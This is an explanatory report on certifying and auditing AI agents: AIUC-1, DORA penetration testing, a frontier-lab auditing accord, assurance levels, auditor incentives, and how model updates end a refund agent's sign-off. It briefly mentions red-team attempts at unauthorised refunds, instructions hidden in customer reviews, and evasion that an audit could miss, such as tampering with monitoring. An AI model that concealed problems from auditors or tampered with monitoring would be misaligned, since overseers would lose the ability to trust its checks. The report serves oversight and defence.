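AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a private American firm, wrote it to cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and risks to society. Each certificate applies to a specific agent system, so a customer can't assume it covers the seller's other agents.

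AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, reports that accredited outside auditors examine the company's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews the auditors' material and issues the certificate. The whole process takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. The certificate lasts 12 months, but only if the agent goes through technical tests at least every three months.

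One of AIUC's examples is an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. The company has to show that its software allows only approved tools, limits the rate or value of transactions and records every use of a tool. Testers then try to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its purpose. The report records the pass criteria, findings, repairs, retest and remaining risk. Even with a full certificate, the company that uses the agent still decides whether that risk is acceptable and whether to release the agent.

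This suits the shop because the tests cover the payment software as well as the model. The shop could not rely on a certificate its AI company obtained for a different product built on the same model.

AIUC's customer is the company that wants the certificate, and AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance. It also combines advising and testing unusually closely. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's staff help the client close gaps in its policies and technical controls, then test the result. Anyone who has helped repair an agent has some reason to conclude that the repair worked. The separate auditors reduce this conflict, but they don't run the technical tests.

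AIUC warns that certification doesn't guarantee safety, and that relying on a few assurance firms could give many companies the same false confidence. A buyer should ask for the date and results of the latest quarterly test, and compare the tools and model version in the certificate with those in the product.

### Threat-led testing of banks

Banks have a more demanding system under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms chosen by regulators to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years. Specialists first study who is likely to attack the bank and how. Testers then spend at least 12 weeks imitating those attackers against the live systems that support its critical functions. Nearly all of the bank's defenders are unaware of the test, so they can't be more careful than usual while it runs.

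The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always hire outside testers. Other firms can use their own staff for two tests in a row, if the authority approves them and finds no conflict of interest, but must hire outside testers for the third. An outside provider must always do the research on likely attackers. Outside testers need proven expertise, insurance that covers their misconduct and negligence, and either a certification or a formal code of conduct. Their team must have a manager with at least five years' relevant experience and at least two other testers with two years each.

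Afterwards, the bank sends the authority a summary of the findings, a repair plan and documents showing that the test followed the rules. For each finding, the plan gives the cause, the proposed repair, its priority and expected completion date, who is responsible, and the risk of leaving it undone. The authority then issues an attestation.

This attestation confirms only that the bank carried out the test properly. A bank whose testers reached the payment system and could have stolen millions can receive the same attestation as one that stopped its testers. The attestation is meant to let authorities in other EU countries accept the test, so that a bank operating in several of them needn't repeat it. It describes a past event and has no expiry date.

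DORA's main advantage over a private certificate is that a public authority sees the repair plan after the test and has power over a bank that ignores it. But three years between tests is far too long for an AI system. If a bank used a payments agent for a critical function, testers could attack it as part of the live system, but the bank might replace the agent's model several times before the next test.

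### What six AI companies have promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, follows the general structure of corporate auditing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that these controls work and that any problems are fixed. An independent outside "auditor or evaluator" also assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from all three and ensures that problems are fixed.

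The Accord had no dates at first. In early December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to the following, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
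| 31 December 2026 | Announce which technical safety controls it plans, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal rules on the least these controls must do |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene its independent board committee to check that it is complying |

The promises are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company can also hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check, so in January an auditor could report on what the company was doing but could hardly say whether it was enough.

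Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the Accord does leave these questions open. A company might argue, for example, that an evaluator it already works with is its auditor. The four layers also don't include a public report or give the auditor power to delay a release. According to Mascellino, Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

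### Four levels of assurance

Readers of a sign-off need to know how thorough the audit was, even when the auditors are qualified. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the leading developers. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditors rely on | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through an ordinary software connection, and largely the company's word | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
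| 2, moderate | Months at least | Mostly direct evidence, such as internal documents, logs and interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside their samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Checks on the hardware itself and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

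A level measures confidence in the conclusion, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it described level 1 as the best that existing practice had achieved and levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, all of which do this kind of work.

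For an ordinary company, the most useful part is the warning about audits that are correct but misleading. An auditor may find that a developer's main product is well controlled but never see an internal tool with much wider permissions. Or the auditor may test a copy with stricter filters than the version customers use. At level 2, auditors must confirm that the system they tested is the one in use. The shop's testers can check this in an afternoon by comparing the two systems' settings.

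These prices are far beyond the shop's budget, and its ten-day test would provide limited assurance at best. The test report can still state the level of assurance and whether the testers read the payment software's code or relied on the shop's description of it, since these are very different grounds for the same conclusion.

### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*. Plants there with high pollution potential had to hire an outside auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The researchers left 240 plants under this system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the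 other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings, and in the second year accurate auditors received a bonus.

Under the old system, the audits were very unreliable. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* reports that 29% of audit reports wrongly put pollution below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% actually did. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a complete audit cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

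The new system made a false pass 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more accurately under the new one, which is strong evidence that the incentives, not the auditors' skill, made the difference. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the reductions came from the worst polluters. Gujarat later adopted the reforms, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

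In another part of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues arranged for government inspectors to visit some plants about four times a year instead of twice. The inspectors reported more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think this was because any penalty was still several steps away. That could also explain the contrast with American banks, whose examiners can order changes.

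J-PAL considers it reasonable to expect similar results in other audit markets. For AI, an effect in the same direction is plausible, but one of the same size is not. A pollution reading has a true value, which a second engineer with the same equipment can measure soon afterwards. But a second red team that breaks an agent the first could not may simply be more skilled. A recheck of red-teaming should therefore repeat the attempts in the first team's records to see whether that team did the work and scored it honestly.

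Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's water and electricity, and had done so to almost 10% of plants in the year before the experiment. Nobody has comparable power under the White House Accord. Random assignment would also be difficult among frontier developers, because few organisations can do the work. It would be easier for ordinary AI agents, which many security firms could test. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, the central fund or the rechecks mattered most.

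Rechecks are probably the easiest of the three to copy. If each reading has a 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the shop, a director outside the product team could choose the security firm, agree a fixed fee before the work starts and pay another firm to repeat a fifth of the tests.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests bigger changes, such as having audits paid for by insurers, an industry levy or a regulator-run fund. Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. The paper doesn't recommend any one of these options because there is little evidence on how well they work.

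### When the model changes a month later

Suppose the security firm's standard for the refund agent has two main conditions. None of 300 attacks may obtain a refund above $50, and attacks on smaller refunds must succeed less than 5% of the time. In the firm's tests, no attack obtains a refund above $50, and 6 of 300 attacks on smaller refunds (2%) succeed. Allowing for chance, the true success rate for smaller refunds is very probably under 4%, so the agent passes. On 2 March, the firm approves the agent for 12 months, with new tests every three months.

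On 2 April the AI company replaces the model. The shop reruns its saved attacks, and those on small refunds now succeed 22 times in 200 (11%). The true rate is probably between 7% and 16%, so the agent no longer meets the standard. If the sign-off could end only on its expiry date, it would have 11 months left, and the firm might not test the new model until 2 June.

The change doesn't invalidate everything the firm found:

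| What the firm concluded on 2 March | Position on 2 April |
|---|---|
| The payment software blocks refunds above $50 without a carrier's scan | Still true if nobody has changed the code; a short test should confirm it |
| The order lookup refuses to reveal other customers' orders | Still true, on the same condition |
| Attacks on small refunds succeed less than 5% of the time | No longer true |
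| The agent ignores instructions hidden in customer reviews | Unknown until the firm tests again |
| The agent refuses few honest requests | Unknown until the firm tests again |
| The agent as a whole meets the standard | No longer true |

AIUC lists a new model version among the changes that should trigger a reassessment. It generally prefers to reassess only the affected parts if the company can show that the rest is unaffected. The firm could therefore skip the payment code and spend a few days retesting the agent's behaviour. Meanwhile, the shop should stop advertising the sign-off. The shop could avoid this gap if the AI company gave notice of the new model and kept the old one available, because the firm could then test the new model before any customer used it.

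Changes like this will end most sign-offs long before their printed date. If such changes happen at random, c times a year on average, the chance that a sign-off survives for t years is:

chance of survival = e^(−c × t)

With six such changes a year, the refund agent's sign-off has a 22% chance of lasting three months and about a 1 in 400 chance of lasting the full year. A payments agent that changes only once a year has a 37% chance of lasting the year. A three-month limit would therefore be more realistic for the refund agent. The limit is still needed in case attackers improve while the agent stays the same.

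### What a careful sign-off should contain

The firm could word its statement for the refund agent like this:

> This sign-off covers refund agent 4.2, with the model version, instructions, filters, tools and payment rules listed in the annex. On 2 March the testers confirmed that customers were using this version. They tested whether an ordinary customer could obtain a refund against policy or see another customer's data. They did not test gift cards, stolen accounts, dishonest employees or languages other than English. They worked for three days with a customer account, then for seven with the system prompt, the list of tools and an engineer. The shop refused a request to read customer complaints, citing privacy. The agent met both conditions of the attached standard. No attack succeeded in 300 attempts above $50, and 6 succeeded in 300 attempts at or below it. The public version omits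 the wording of the six successful attacks, and the shop asked for no other removals. The sign-off ends on 2 June, or sooner if there is any change to the model, instructions, filters, tools, permissions, data sources or payment rules, a serious incident, or news of an attack that would make the agent fail either condition. The shop paid a fixed fee, agreed before testing began. The testers did not design or repair the agent, and the shop alone decides whether to use it.

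If the testers wanted to cover something and couldn't, the exclusion should come with a reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes between a lack of time or money, a risk that doesn't apply and a refusal of access. It also recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. Privacy is a fairly good reason for withholding customer complaints, but the shop could have removed the names, so the testers should not imply that customers had reported no problems.

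The list of events that end the sign-off is deliberately broad, so even correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would technically end it. To keep this manageable, the firm could let the shop's named owner report small edits within a day, then decide whether each one needs a new test. The product team shouldn't make that decision, because it would have to stop advertising the sign-off if a new test were needed.

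The lead tester should sign the statement personally. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that this requirement has improved results in financial auditing. If the shop wants a shorter version for its website, the firm should confirm that the summary is fair. "An outside firm tested our refund agent in February against these two conditions" would be fair, with a link to the full statement. The shop should take the summary down when the sign-off ends.
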